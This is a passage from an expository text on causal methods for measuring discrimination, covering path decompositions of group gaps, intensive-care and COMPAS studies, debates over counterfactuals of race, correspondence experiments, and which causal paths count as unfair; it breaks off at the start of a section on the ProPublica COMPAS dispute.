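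Specifying the attribute resolves part of the disagreement. A person's sex has little influence on the neighbourhood they grow up in, but religion can influence where someone lives, since a convert may move to be near a congregation. For race, the earlier distinction between circumstances at birth and in adulthood applies to both neighbourhood and income. *Causal Humility* (2026) makes a related point about fairness, that a variable may be a legitimate intermediate step in one account and a proxy for accumulated disadvantage in another.

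In the 2024 analysis of interactions, Plečko classified intensive-care patients' other illnesses as common causes of race and death. In a 2025 study using the same hospital's data, Plečko and a larger team classified them as intermediate variables instead. The later choice seems better, since being Black in the United States can affect a person's long-term health through living conditions and access to care.

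### Deaths in intensive care

That study, *An Algorithmic Approach for Causal Health Equity* (Plečko, Secombe and colleagues, 2025), is one of the largest applications of the formula. It covers 1,035,890 patients admitted to intensive care in 181 Australian hospitals between 2018 and 2024, and 38,844 admitted in one Boston hospital between 2008 and 2019. The researchers compared Indigenous with non-Indigenous patients in Australia, and African-American with white patients in the United States. In both countries, between 7% and 8% of patients died in hospital.

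The common causes were age, sex and, in Australia, the socioeconomic status of the patient's postcode. The intermediate variables included how ill patients were on admission, their diagnosis and whether the admission was planned. The gaps below are the majority's death rate minus the minority's, in percentage points, so a positive number means minority patients did better.

| | Gap | Spurious | Indirect | Direct |
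|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | −0.4 | +1.8 | −2.7 | +0.5 |
| United States | +0.8 | +1.1 | −1.3 | +1.0 |

The overall gap has opposite signs in the two countries, but each part has the same sign in both. Minority patients were younger, by 13.6 years on average in Australia and 6.3 in the United States, which lowered their risk of death. They also had worse chronic health and more unplanned admissions, which raised that risk. Among patients with the same recorded characteristics, minority patients were more likely to survive.

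This last result is surprising. Plečko and colleagues doubted a biological explanation because the advantage appeared in medical but not surgical admissions, and in two populations with very different ancestry. Unrecorded poverty was also an unlikely explanation, since it would normally raise minority patients' risk. They suggest that the advantage comes from who gets admitted. If minority patients have poorer access to primary care, more of them end up in intensive care with conditions that a family doctor could have treated earlier. Majority patients with the same diagnosis would then tend to be sicker. This is selection bias of the kind described for police stops, with admission as the collider.

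Because the Australian database covers 98% of the country's intensive-care units, the researchers could compare admissions with the population. After adjustment for age, Indigenous people were 182% more likely than others to enter intensive care for a medical reason and 79% more likely to enter after emergency surgery, but 14% less likely to enter after planned surgery. Across twelve combinations of age group and admission type, the survival advantage tended to increase with the excess of admissions (correlation 0.45, 95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.68). Indigenous patients who survived were also more likely to return to intensive care, mostly in the same combinations.

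This evidence is consistent with the explanation but doesn't establish it. A high admission rate could also mean that serious illness is more common among Indigenous people, in which case the additional patients need not be milder cases. Plečko and colleagues acknowledge that data on how common the diseases are would help. Their explanation also requires that minority patients were less ill than their severity scores indicated. Still, the +0.5 and +1.0 are poor evidence that hospitals treat minority patients better. The researchers proposed monitoring admission rates by region. In one part of Western Australia, they found that Indigenous people were up to ten times as likely as others to enter intensive care.

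Selection may also have affected the spurious part. Being Indigenous does not change anyone's age, but it may change the age at which people become ill enough for intensive care. Plečko and colleagues think that chronic illness and poor access to primary care are the most likely reasons minority patients arrive younger. If so, some of the +1.8 is not spurious, because it results from the effect of being Indigenous on who is admitted. Socioeconomic status raises a similar problem. Indigenous patients came from poorer postcodes, which increased their risk. If being Indigenous affects where people live and what they earn, this added risk belongs in the indirect part. Moving it there would lower the indirect part below −2.7 and raise the spurious part above +1.8.

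The researchers also found significant interactions in both countries, including one between the direct and indirect paths. The sizes of the parts therefore depend somewhat on the order in which the researchers make the changes.

*Causal Fairness for Survival Analysis* (Plečko, 2026) follows patients after they leave hospital. It uses the probability of being alive after t days as the outcome and splits the group gap separately for each t. The data cover 249,958 Australian intensive-care patients, of whom 10,436 were Indigenous. The survival gap in favour of non-Indigenous patients grew for the first three weeks after admission, then shrank, and was statistically indistinguishable from zero from about day 80.

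The parts did not shrink with the overall gap. By day 50, the indirect path had lowered Indigenous patients' survival by almost 3 percentage points, and this disadvantage grew until day 180. Their younger age increasingly favoured them, and the direct part also favoured them. Someone who saw only the gap at six months might conclude that the two groups fared alike for the same reasons. Zhang and Bareinboim had already simulated a more extreme case, in which the gap was less than one percentage point although the direct and indirect parts were about 80 points each, with opposite signs.

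Plečko names two unmeasured variables that could distort the Australian results. Genetic variation may be associated with Indigenous status and affect susceptibility to disease. Living in a remote area is associated with Indigenous status, and it can affect how ill people are on arrival and how they fare after discharge. Remoteness could therefore bias both the split between the causal and spurious parts and the split of the causal part into direct and indirect.

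### Bounds when the parts cannot be identified

When such variables are missing, we may still be able to give a range for each part. In the first version of the referral example, the split between causal and spurious depends on one unknown number, the rate at which the employer would have hired the believers if they had not been believers. Without assumptions, this rate could be anything from 0 to 1. The causal part, 0.185 minus this rate, could therefore be anything from −0.815 to +0.185, and the spurious part anything from −0.533 to +0.467. The two must add up to −0.348, so knowing one gives the other, but the data alone are not enough to determine the sign of either.

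Assuming a limit on the unmeasured confounding narrows the range. Adjusting for education gives 0.325 for the unknown rate. If we assume that unmeasured confounding has shifted this estimate by at most 0.1 in either direction, the causal part must lie between −0.24 and −0.04, so belief must have harmed believers' chances. *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (2023) develops this approach for the direct, indirect and spurious effects. The analyst chooses a limit on the strength of the unobserved confounding and obtains upper and lower bounds for each effect.

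*Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) sets no such limit. The method first looks for causal graphs that fit the independences in the data, and the analyst discards any that conflict with background knowledge. For each remaining graph, a computer then generates thousands of complete models that include hidden variables and are consistent with the data. It calculates the direct, indirect and spurious effects in every model and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

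This is feasible because a hidden variable with a limited number of possible values can represent any confounding the graph allows. With four observed yes-or-no variables that all share hidden causes, 17 values (2⁴ + 1) are enough. In a simulation with 50,000 observations, the true direct, indirect and spurious effects all fell inside the intervals.

Rho and colleagues then applied the method to COMPAS, a commercial algorithm that scores US defendants' risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. The outcome was a score above 5. The table gives the gaps and intervals in percentage points, with the signs set so that the parts add up to the gap.

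| Comparison | Gap | Direct | Indirect | Spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African-American defendants minus all others | +25.4 | 0 | 0 | +23.5 to +27.7 |
| Over 30 minus under 30 | −20.2 | −45.1 to −3.3 | −11.1 to −3.5 | −26.1 to +31.6 |
| Men minus women | +6.3 | 0 | −2.0 to +16.6 | −12.8 to +15.2 |

For age, the data support a negative direct effect but leave its size very uncertain. For sex, neither the indirect nor the spurious part has a clear sign. Data on more defendants would not narrow these intervals to a single number, because much of their width comes from hidden variables rather than sampling error. The intervals also leave out the most extreme 5% of the generated models, and how often a given model appears depends partly on the procedure's starting probabilities, so the intervals are not worst-case bounds. Rho and colleagues suggest using the smallest and largest generated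 values to approximate the worst case.

The interval for race is narrow for a different reason. Rho and colleagues' graph has no arrow from race to the charge, the number of prior offences or the score, so the whole gap has to be spurious. Plečko and Bareinboim's 2022 graph for COMPAS has arrows from race to prior offences and to the charge, which would make some of the gap indirect. Rho and colleagues also introduce their method with a diagram in which race affects a person's criminal record because judges may be stricter with some defendants. The method can combine models from several graphs, but for COMPAS they used only one for each attribute. The interval of 23.5 to 27.7 therefore does not reflect any uncertainty about whether race affects a defendant's record.

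## What it means to change someone's race, sex or religion

Each causal effect calculated so far compares people's outcomes with the outcomes the same people would have if their attribute were different. Courts make a similar comparison when they ask whether an employer would have acted differently if a person's sex had been different. The comparison is fairly easy to imagine for religious belief, because people convert, but harder for race. A Black applicant who had been born white would probably have grown up in a different neighbourhood and gone to a different school, and might never have applied for the job. Statisticians, philosophers and legal scholars disagree about which of these differences the comparison should include, and some doubt that the comparison makes sense.

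### Attributes that nobody could assign

Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, argued that something can be a cause only if it could in principle be a treatment in an experiment. The experiment may be unethical or impractical, but it must be possible for each person to receive either treatment. Holland thought race and sex fail this condition because changing them would turn the person into somebody else.

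Holland compared three explanations of why a woman did well in an exam. The first is that her teacher coached her, and we can compare her result with the one she would have had without coaching. The second is that she is a woman, which Holland thought could only mean that women do better than men on average. The third, that she studied, is a borderline case because studying is voluntary. An experimenter could stop her from studying, but that is different from her choosing not to. Religious belief seems to be a similar case, since people can take it up or give it up but nobody can assign it at random.

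On this view, P(Y|do(A=a)) has no meaning when A is race, and a racial gap in hiring is only an association. Race can still be useful in causal research, and *Causation and Race* (Holland, 2003) argues that its main role is to show how the effect of something else, such as a change in a test's design, differs between groups.

Marcellesi (2013), in *Is race a cause?*, objects that the definition of a causal effect requires only that a person could have had the other value of the attribute, which can be possible even if no experiment could bring it about. Holland's rule also excludes causes that most people would accept. For example, Holland denied that a child's performance in primary school can cause their choice of secondary school, although it helps determine which schools will admit them.

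Marcellesi also describes an experiment that might randomise race. Thirty days after conception, researchers would assign genes to embryos at random by genetic engineering, and assign environments by swapping them between mothers. This would not break any law of nature, but it would not change a person's race if race depends on who their biological parents are. Even if it worked, the experiment would measure the total effect of race from before birth onwards, including effects through family, school and neighbourhood. Someone who suspects an employer of discrimination is usually interested in a much smaller part of that effect.

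More ordinary changes of race may also be possible. Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, mention people who pass as members of another race and people whose racial category changes when they move. If race depends partly on how a society classifies people, the same person could have belonged to a different race. They also compare race with smoking, whose effects we can estimate even though forcing people to smoke would be unethical. That comparison does not answer Holland's objection, because he already allowed for experiments that are merely unethical or impractical.

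### Changing what the decision-maker perceives

Greiner and Rubin (2011) avoid the problem in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics* by studying perceptions of a trait instead of the trait itself. A researcher who cannot change an applicant's race can still change what an employer believes about it. In *Timing Is Everything*, Greiner suggests that the treatment begins when the decision-maker first perceives the trait. The analyst can then adjust for anything determined before that moment, as the study of prosecutors' charging decisions did with criminal records.

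The approach changes the role of referrals in the hiring example. In the version where congregations helped believers to get referrals, belief raised an applicant's chance of being hired by 0.05 through referrals and lowered it by 0.15 through the employer's response, for a total effect of −0.10. Suppose the employer first learns about belief from the application, when the applicant either has a referral or does not. The referral is then on a back-door path between perceived belief and hiring:

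perceived belief ← belief → referral → hiring.

The analyst now has to adjust for referrals as well as education, and the total effect of perceived belief is −0.15. This equals the direct effect of belief, but we no longer have to imagine changing the applicant.

Marcellesi raises three objections. First, employers also respond to perceived experience and perceived education, so replacing only race with a perception seems arbitrary. This is true but barely weakens the approach, since an employer can respond to a fact about an applicant only by learning or guessing it. Second, it is often unclear whose perception matters. A pay gap across an economy results from the decisions of many employers, and a gap in health may reflect decades of contact with teachers, landlords and doctors. Greiner and Rubin acknowledge this difficulty, and their approach is much better suited to studying a single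 decision than many decisions over a lifetime.

The third objection concerns mistakes about a person's race. If an employer judges race by skin colour and pays darker-skinned workers less, some members of the disadvantaged race will escape the penalty and some people of other races will suffer it. Marcellesi thinks this is discrimination by colour rather than race. In *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) cite the opposite view from the legal scholars Angela Onwuachi-Willig and Mario Barnes, who argue that a person can suffer racial discrimination whatever their actual race, because the wrong is in responding to the meaning society has given race.

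Researchers can also keep race as the cause and treat what they change as a signal of it. Weinberger points out in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* that many experiments work this way. The graph is then race → signal → decision, and changing the signal shows the effect of race along that path. Weinberger adds that deciding what counts as a signal of race requires sociological and moral judgement as well as causal knowledge.

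### Randomising the name on a résumé

In a correspondence experiment, researchers send fictitious applications to real employers and randomly choose the name on each one. A name that is common among Black people and rare among white people signals that the applicant is probably Black.

In ordinary hiring records, names are associated with much else. An applicant's family affects both the name and the education, which gives

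name ← family → education → callback.

The experiment assigns names at random, as a randomised drug trial assigns treatments. This leaves no back-door path, even through unknown causes, so the difference in callback rates between the names estimates the causal effect of the name. The experiment also meets Holland's condition, because each employer could have received either version.

Sending both versions of a résumé to the same employer would not remove the need for randomisation. A person's workload and attention can change between one file and the next, so the second file may not get the response it would have got if it had come first, as Leavitt (2026) explains for prosecutors in *Which Effect of Race?*. This is less of a problem when a language model screens the résumés, because a tester can submit the same résumé under both names in separate sessions and repeat each submission to average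 out random variation in the output. The tester still has to interpret any difference in results between the names.

The best-known correspondence experiment is Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan's, published in 2004. Mossé and colleagues report that applications with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names, which would be, for example, 9 callbacks per 100 applications instead of 6. A better résumé also increased callbacks more for applicants with white-sounding names.

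#### What else a name conveys

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann cite several studies in which distinctively Black names led people to form beliefs about the person's social class or criminal record. Leavitt finds that people rated the name "Josué" as much more foreign than white-sounding names, and as somewhat more working-class and less Republican. An employer who rejects a résumé because of its name may be responding to any of these impressions.

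Whether this is a flaw in the experiment depends on how the impression arises. An employer might notice that an applicant is Black and infer from this that the applicant is poor. The inference is then part of the effect of perceived race:

name → perceived race → perceived class → callback.

But a name can also suggest poverty by itself, as some names do among white people. The path name → perceived class → callback then does not pass through perceived race. Leavitt argues that ratings of names cannot separate the two cases, because researchers cannot observe the order in which a reader forms impressions.

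Researchers can sometimes keep people from guessing a piece of information by supplying it. In an experiment that Leavitt describes, Butler and Broockman wrote to US state legislators under racially distinctive names and also signalled the supposed writer's political party. Without that signal, the legislators might have guessed the party from the writer's race and favoured their own supporters. If the legislators believed the signal, any remaining difference in how they responded to the names had a source other than guesses about party.

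A name can also convey too little, since some employers will not associate it with any race. Suppose a Black-sounding name lowers the callback rate by 3 percentage points but changes the perceived race for only 60% of employers. If the name has no effect on the other 40%, the effect among employers whose perception changed is 3/0.6 = 5 points. This calculation also assumes that no employer takes the Black-sounding name as white and the white-sounding name as Black. Many studies do not ask decision-makers what race they perceived, so they can report only the smaller effect, averaged over all employers.

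#### What these experiments cannot detect

A correspondence experiment leaves out everything that happened before the application. If researchers ran one in the hiring example and could somehow follow the applications through to a decision, they would find the −0.15, but not the 0.05 that believers gain through referrals or the gap of about 0.21 due to education, because they themselves would have chosen the referrals and education on the résumés.

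Most such experiments also measure only callbacks, so an employer who interviews everyone and then hires only white applicants would appear to treat the groups equally. Mossé and colleagues mention this limitation and another about small effects. Researchers would need about 13,500 applications under each name to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in callbacks from 10% to 9% at the usual 5% level. Yet small differences can accumulate over a career. A group whose chance of promotion is 5% lower than another's at each of ten steps has a 40% lower chance of passing all ten. Finding no difference in callbacks is therefore much weaker evidence about discrimination in general than finding a large difference.

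### Race as a bundle of elements

Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, propose treating race as a collection of elements that researchers can study separately. We may be unable to change a person's race, but we can often change a name or a neighbourhood, or find people who differ in one of them. One kind of study exposes decision-makers to a racial cue, and another compares people within a racial group who differ in one element.

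This approach makes it clear what each study changes, but it gives several effects of race instead of one. Mossé and colleagues give the example of changing the university on a résumé from Harvard to Howard, which is historically Black. Like changing "Greg" to "Jamal", this makes the applicant seem more likely to be Black, but the effect on callbacks may be quite different. The effects of changing each element separately also may not add up to the effect of changing them together. An employer might ignore a Black-sounding name or a Black neighbourhood alone, but reject applicants who have both.

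Issa Kohler-Hausmann has raised another worry, that changing something that signals race may also change what it signals. Mossé and colleagues illustrate this with names. If researchers flooded a city with résumés from applicants called Jamal, recruiters might change their minds about how common the name is among Black people, and the name would no longer signal race in the same way. Most experiments are too small for this to matter, but a policy that changed many people's neighbourhoods or schools could well alter what those things signal about race.

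### Whether race has a boundary

Sen and Wasow's approach still lets researchers change one element while holding the others fixed. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that this does not isolate race because race partly consists of the social facts being held fixed. They draw on critical race theory, a tradition in legal scholarship that regards race as a product of unequal social relations rather than a biological division.

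To show what perceiving a category involves, they imagine a society whose members believe that a witch is anyone who weighs less than a duck, and who recognise witches by their warts and pointed hats. An anthropologist shows them a woman waving a stick, sometimes with the hat and warts and sometimes without, and records whether they scream. If the hat and warts conveyed only the woman's weight, the two scenes would differ only in how much she seemed to weigh. But members of this society see a witch casting a spell in one scene and a woman talking to herself in the other, so the hat and warts also change how they interpret the stick-waving.

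Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think race works in a similar way. In one psychological study they cite, people were more likely to see a push as violent when the person pushing was Black. In another, people were more likely to classify someone as white when that person wore high-status clothing. A prosecutor may likewise find a record with no prior arrests more surprising for a Black man than for a white man, and take it as stronger evidence of good character.

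Their neighbourhood example uses Brownsville, a low-income and largely Black part of Brooklyn. Suppose researchers comparing how prosecutors treat Black and white people list Brownsville as the place of arrest in every file. The files now match on location but differ in how typical that location is, since a prosecutor would expect it for a Black person and find it unusual for a white one.

If this is right, it also affects the earlier calculations, which treated race (A) and things such as neighbourhood (M) as separate variables, with an arrow A → M. If neighbourhood is part of race, that arrow does not represent a cause and its effect, and the distinction between the direct and indirect effects of race depends on where someone draws the boundary of the category.

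The same problem arises in judging whether an algorithm is fair. An algorithm satisfies counterfactual fairness if it would have made the same prediction about a person had they belonged to a different group. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, discuss predicting law students' first-year grades from their race, sex, earlier grades and entrance-test scores. They argue that imagining a student with a different race may require an incoherent theory of what race is. They also describe the method as changing a student's race and nothing else. The formal definition, however, holds only the background causes fixed and lets race change the student's grades and test scores.

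We still have to decide what should change. *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML lies a ridiculously hard social science problem* (2023), a blog post, discusses Hu's example of Jamal, a Black student with a grade average of 3.7 at a mostly Black high school. We might compare Jamal with a white student who also has a 3.7. But if Jamal faced obstacles that lowered his grades, a white student who was otherwise like him would have had a higher average, and might also have gone to a different school, where a 3.7 could mean something else. Each choice gives Jamal a different white counterpart, and an employer could treat him the same as one and worse than another.

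Hu and Kohler-Hausmann conclude that researchers must make a moral decision about which similarities ought to lead to equal treatment. They apply this to the study of felony arrests, which found similar charging rates for Black and white people in similar cases. Suppose police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct. A Black person with two prior arrests may then have behaved no worse than a white person with one. If prosecutors should take this into account, similar charging rates for similar records do not show that they treated Black people fairly. By the same reasoning, a higher charging rate for white people with the same record would not necessarily mean discrimination against them.

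This last argument does not depend on the idea that race has no boundary. A conventional graph with separate variables for conduct, policing and arrest records would also show that equal records can conceal unequal conduct. The psychological evidence also gives the larger claim mixed support. To find that race changes how observers interpret a push, researchers had to hold the push fixed and compare reactions when people of different races did the pushing. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann do not reject such experiments, but they think researchers should defend their choice of what to hold fixed instead of presenting it as a purely statistical matter.

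### Describing race at two levels

Someone who accepts that names and neighbourhoods partly make up race may still want to say that race causes worse treatment. But a causal graph requires that we can change each variable without automatically changing another. If a name is part of race, a graph that contains both breaks this rule.

Mossé and colleagues propose putting race and its parts in separate graphs. They explain the idea with a bird trained to peck at red objects. When the bird pecks at a crimson object, we can say it did so because the object was crimson or because it was red. We cannot change an object from red to blue without changing its shade, so colour and shade do not belong in one graph as cause and effect. But we can draw one graph with shades and another with colours, with a rule that assigns each shade to a colour. The colour graph is accurate if every change of shade that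 turns red into blue has the same effect on pecking. This relationship between the graphs is called causal abstraction.

For race, the detailed graph includes appearance, ancestry, name and education, and the rule states which combinations make someone Black or white. Changing a person's race means changing enough of these things for the rule to assign a different race. A correspondence experiment compares the people who could have the résumé with the name Greg, most of whom are white, with the people who could have the résumé with the name Jamal, most of whom are Black. The difference in callbacks measures the effect of race if other ways of changing race would have had the same effect.

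That condition is hard to meet. In the hiring example, an application might reveal belief by listing a religious school or volunteer work at a congregation. Suppose the employer lowers an applicant's chances by 0.05 for the school and by 0.25 for the volunteering. If the two signals are equally common, the average effect of belief is −0.15, but that is far from the effect for either kind of applicant and would change if one signal became more common. Mossé and colleagues allow the effects to differ a little and say it is an open question whether the effects of race are similar enough across situations.

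A researcher also needs a reason to compare the particular people that an experiment represents. Suppose a man and a woman go to job interviews with the same résumé and answers, both wearing skirts and make-up. The woman is following convention and the man is breaking it, so the experiment is a good test of how employers treat men who dress unconventionally, but a poor test of how they treat most men and women. Mossé and colleagues therefore separate the question of whether clothing is part of gender from whether an experiment should hold it fixed. A researcher can believe that clothing is part of gender and still dress the man and the woman alike to study unconventional men.

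Their method also distinguishes two comparisons that critics of causal models sometimes confuse. If a girl's parents forbid her to watch *Game of Thrones* because she is a child, we can ask whether they would let her watch it if she were an adult, and whether they would let her if the rules for children were different. For race, the first comparison changes one person's race, and the second changes what belonging to that race involves in a society. Both are causal questions, but a correspondence experiment addresses only the first.

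Causal abstraction answers the objection that race and its parts cannot fit into a causal model, but it does not determine which things are parts of race. Mossé and colleagues also do not claim to defend the assumptions that correspondence experiments need.

### Two effects from one experiment

Leavitt argues that both sides assume unnecessarily that an effect of race must be defined with everything else held equal. A white person arrested in Brownsville may be unusual but is still white, because society assigns race mainly by actual or presumed descent. We can therefore vary race and neighbourhood independently. We can also compare a Black person in a typically Black neighbourhood with a white person in a typically white one, and the difference in a prosecutor's response to their files is still a causal effect.

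Let A be the race stated in a file and V the other features in it. Write Y(a, v) for the decision that a file with race a and features v would produce. The all-else-equal effect gives both races the same distribution of features, ρ(v):

Σ_v {E[Y(1, v)] − E[Y(0, v)]} · ρ(v).

The within-race effect gives each race its own distribution, q₁(v) or q₀(v):

Σ_v E[Y(1, v)] · q₁(v) − Σ_v E[Y(0, v)] · q₀(v).

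A researcher can also hold some features equal and let others differ. A study of police use of force might compare Black and white civilians who are equally likely to be carrying a weapon but whose clothes and neighbourhoods differ as they do in reality.

Leavitt shows that one randomised experiment can estimate all of these effects, as long as every decision-maker has the same chance of receiving each kind of file and every relevant combination of characteristics occurs. Sending files marked Black more often to prosecutors who charge more readily would distort the results. Long criminal records can be more common in files marked Black without causing this problem, because the researcher can average the decisions for each combination of race and record, then apply whatever weights the question requires.

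To show that the choice matters, Leavitt reanalysed an experiment by Zárate and colleagues on how Hispanic adults in the United States evaluate political candidates. Each participant read about Josh Martin, described as white, or Josué Martínez, described as Latino. They then heard the candidate give a campaign speech, either entirely in English or with two sentences of Spanish in an American or a native accent. The same actor recorded the speeches for both candidates. Participants rated the candidate on a scale from 0 to 1 that combined trust, liking, willingness to vote for him and feeling represented.

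Leavitt used only the two Spanish versions for the main comparison and took the weights from 126 candidates for the US House of Representatives who advertised in Spanish between 2010 and 2018.

| | American accent | Native accent |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating, white candidate | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Average rating, Hispanic candidate | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Share of white candidates with this accent | 0.96 | 0.04 |
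| Share of Hispanic candidates with this accent | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Common weight for both groups | 0.48 | 0.52 |

With the common weights, the effect of being Hispanic is −0.01 (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.03), so there is no sign that participants preferred a candidate from their own ethnic group. With each group's own weights, the Hispanic candidate averages 0.60 and the white candidate 0.50, an effect of 0.10 (0.04 to 0.15) that Leavitt interprets as a preference for the Hispanic candidate.

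The difference in ratings comes from accent. Participants preferred a native accent by 13 or 14 points whichever candidate had it, and Hispanic candidates have one much more often. If we treat accent as an intermediate variable, the table gives an indirect effect of about 0.11 and a direct effect of about −0.01. Whether we call the whole 0.10 an effect of ethnicity depends on whether we think of speaking native Spanish as part of being a Hispanic candidate or as a separate skill that voters rewarded.

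The common weights have a drawback too, because they make the all-else-equal calculation depend heavily on a kind of candidate that voters rarely meet. Only 4% of the white candidates who campaigned in Spanish had a native accent, but the calculation gives that accent a weight of 52%.

The all-else-equal result also depends on leaving out the English speeches. Among participants who heard English, Leavitt estimates that perceiving the candidate as Hispanic raised the rating by 0.14 (0.08 to 0.20). The name and label changed how 86% of these participants perceived the candidate's ethnicity, so the two candidates' ratings differed by about 0.12. With equal weight on all three kinds of speech, the all-else-equal effect would be roughly 0.04 instead of −0.01. With language held fixed, then, the experiment shows a preference for the Hispanic candidate only when the candidate speaks English.

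Accent also affected which ethnicity people perceived. When the white candidate spoke Spanish with a native accent, 35% of participants took him to be Hispanic, compared with 8% when he spoke English. When the Hispanic candidate spoke Spanish with an American accent, 35% took him to be white, compared with 6% when he spoke English. These results support Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's point that people perceive race partly through features that researchers might try to hold fixed. They also show that an experiment can measure how much a particular feature matters.

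The same choice arises for religion. Leavitt describes a French experiment by Adida, Laitin and Valfort in which all the fictitious job applicants were of Senegalese origin and only their religion differed. Employers were less likely to respond positively to the Muslim applicant. Because the applicants shared the same origin, attitudes to immigrants from a particular country are unlikely to explain the result. But public debate in France is mostly about Muslims of North African origin and Christians of European origin, and neither group appears in the experiment. A comparison between those two groups would combine employers' responses to religion, origin and language. It would isolate the effect of religion less well, but it would better measure the difference in treatment that a typical Muslim applicant in France can expect.

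## Which paths make a group difference unfair

Splitting a group difference into paths does not show which of them are wrongful. In the second version of the hiring example, the penalty for belief accounts for 10 percentage points of the gap and education for another 21. We cannot tell from the hiring records whether the employer should answer for both, one or neither.

### Unfairness as an unfair causal path

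Chiappa and Isaac propose that a dataset contains unfairness when at least one causal path from the attribute is unfair. Someone has to judge which paths are unfair. In their graph of university admissions, Chiappa and Isaac regard the direct path from sex to the decision as certainly unfair, because a man and a woman with the same qualifications who apply to the same department could be treated differently.

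The path through department choice is harder to judge. If a college is responsible only for how it treats the applications it receives, it may be fair to reject women more often because more of them chose competitive departments. If the college is also partly responsible for what happens to people before they apply, the same path is unfair when women avoid some departments because other people discouraged them. In Berkeley's six largest departments, women have a small advantage if we exclude the path through department choice, and a disadvantage of 14 percentage points if we include it. The link from department to admission would also be unfair if the university had cut admission rates in the departments that women preferred. To check this, we would need evidence on how it allocated places.

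Once we have judged which paths are unfair, we can correct the prediction for an individual. In the version of the hiring example where congregations help believers to get referrals, a highly educated believer with a referral has a 63% chance of being hired. If only the direct path is unfair, we replace belief with non-belief on that path alone, and the chance rises to 78%. If we also think it unfair that congregations share vacancies only with members, the correction depends on whether this applicant would have had a referral as a non-believer. Belief raises the share with a referral from 20% to 70%. If belief never prevents anyone from getting a referral, two in seven referred believers would have had one as non-believers, and the corrected chance is 71%.

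Sometimes people want to keep the direct path and block an indirect one. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) describes an admissions committee that wants to consider race directly, as a form of affirmative action, while blocking the influence of race through culturally biased tests. Zhang and Bareinboim suggest that the direct advantage in such cases should not exceed the disadvantage left along the other paths. Under this rule, an employer that doesn't penalize belief could raise believers' chances by up to 20.8 points.

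### Whether a back-door path can be unfair

Chiappa and Isaac leave back-door paths out of their account because they consider them "not problematic". Their example is the original hiring graph, where the whole gap comes from education. Zhang and Bareinboim use the same case, but they classify gaps that arise along back-door paths as spurious discrimination.

The two pairs of authors disagree less about this case than their terms suggest. Zhang and Bareinboim stipulate that education is a legitimate ground for hiring because the business depends on it, and neither pair thinks the employer wronged believers. Zhang and Bareinboim use "spurious discrimination" to name the route by which the gap arose, and one still has to ask whether the employer can justify that route.

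Redlining is a harder case, in which a lender refuses most loan applications from certain neighbourhoods that have more Black residents than others. We can reuse the hiring numbers, with A as race, C as neighbourhood and Y as loan approval. The lender approves 70% of applications from one area and 20% from the other. The approval rate is 21 points lower for Black applicants than for white applicants, although nobody at the bank looked at race.

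If race affects where people live, for instance because landlords turn Black families away, the graph contains the causal path race → neighbourhood → loan. Chiappa and Isaac can then call the path unfair, and in their own graph for criminal justice they do put neighbourhood on a causal path from race. But most people first live where their parents live, so one could also draw

race ← family history → neighbourhood → loan.

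Zhang and Bareinboim mention redlining both as discrimination by proxy and as a gap that arises through confounding. If we include family history in the graph and treat all back-door paths as harmless, we would conclude that the lender has done nothing unfair. The lender treats the same people in the same way whichever graph we draw, so this part of the disagreement is about how to draw the graph.

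Agreeing on the causal graph does not settle which paths are unfair. Suppose an employer turns away applicants who grew up in one district, for no reason connected with the job, and schools in that district encourage religious belief. The district is a common cause of belief and hiring, and belief has no effect on hiring. Believers are still hired less often because of an unjustified rule. Chiappa and Isaac's position implies that this is not unfair with respect to religion, while Zhang and Bareinboim's allows it to be called unfair. The original hiring case seems fair because education matters for the job, and the direction of the arrow between education and belief has little bearing on that judgment.

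A decision-maker can also use a back-door path on purpose. *Unfair Utility Functions and First Steps Towards Improving Them* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Peters, 2023) gives the example of an employer who wants to avoid hiring people who will take parental leave. Future leave has no effect on the application, but the employer can guess it from the applicant's age and sex. Any rule based on the application, even one designed to predict leave, therefore passes a test that checks only for effects of leave. A lender who chooses neighbourhoods for their racial make-up does something similar. Back-door paths can therefore be unfair, and it is better to ask why the decision-maker relies on the variable.

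### Three criteria for predictions

Many tests of fairness for algorithms do not mention paths. They compare a prediction Ŷ with the attribute A and the recorded outcome Y:

- Equal selection rates, also called demographic or statistical parity, require Ŷ to be independent of A.
- Equal error rates require Ŷ to be independent of A among people with the same Y.
- Calibration requires Y to be independent of A among people with the same Ŷ.

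Requiring equal selection rates across groups rules out any dependence of selection on the attribute, whether it comes from an effect or from a common cause. This criterion suits cases where every open path is unfair. It is too strict for an employer who fairly relies on education. Bhadane and colleagues point out that it also runs into Simpson's paradox in the Berkeley admissions case.

The attribute can also affect individual people's outcomes when selection rates are equal. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, considers a predictor that measures how many standard deviations each person's score is from their own group's average. If scores follow a bell curve in each group, selection rates are equal at any threshold. But a woman well above the women's average might have been below the men's average if she had been a man. Whether this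 happens depends on how closely the scores people would have as women correlate with the scores they would have as men, and we cannot observe that because nobody has both scores.

Equal error rates and calibration compare the prediction with the recorded outcome, so they allow any dependence on group membership that the record contains. Suppose a company trains an algorithm on the decisions of the employer who penalised believers, and the algorithm predicts every decision correctly. Its error rates are zero in both groups, and everyone it selects was hired, so it meets both criteria. Yet it selects 22.5% of believers and 53.3% of non-believers, which reproduces the penalty in full.

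### The COMPAS dispute

In 2016, journalists at ProPublica argued that COMPAS, the risk score for US defendants, was biased against Black people. They used data from Broward County, Florida, where a score of 5 or more out of 10 counts as medium or high risk. Chiappa and Isaac give the main figures:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended | 52% | 39% |
| Rated medium or high risk | 58% | 33% |
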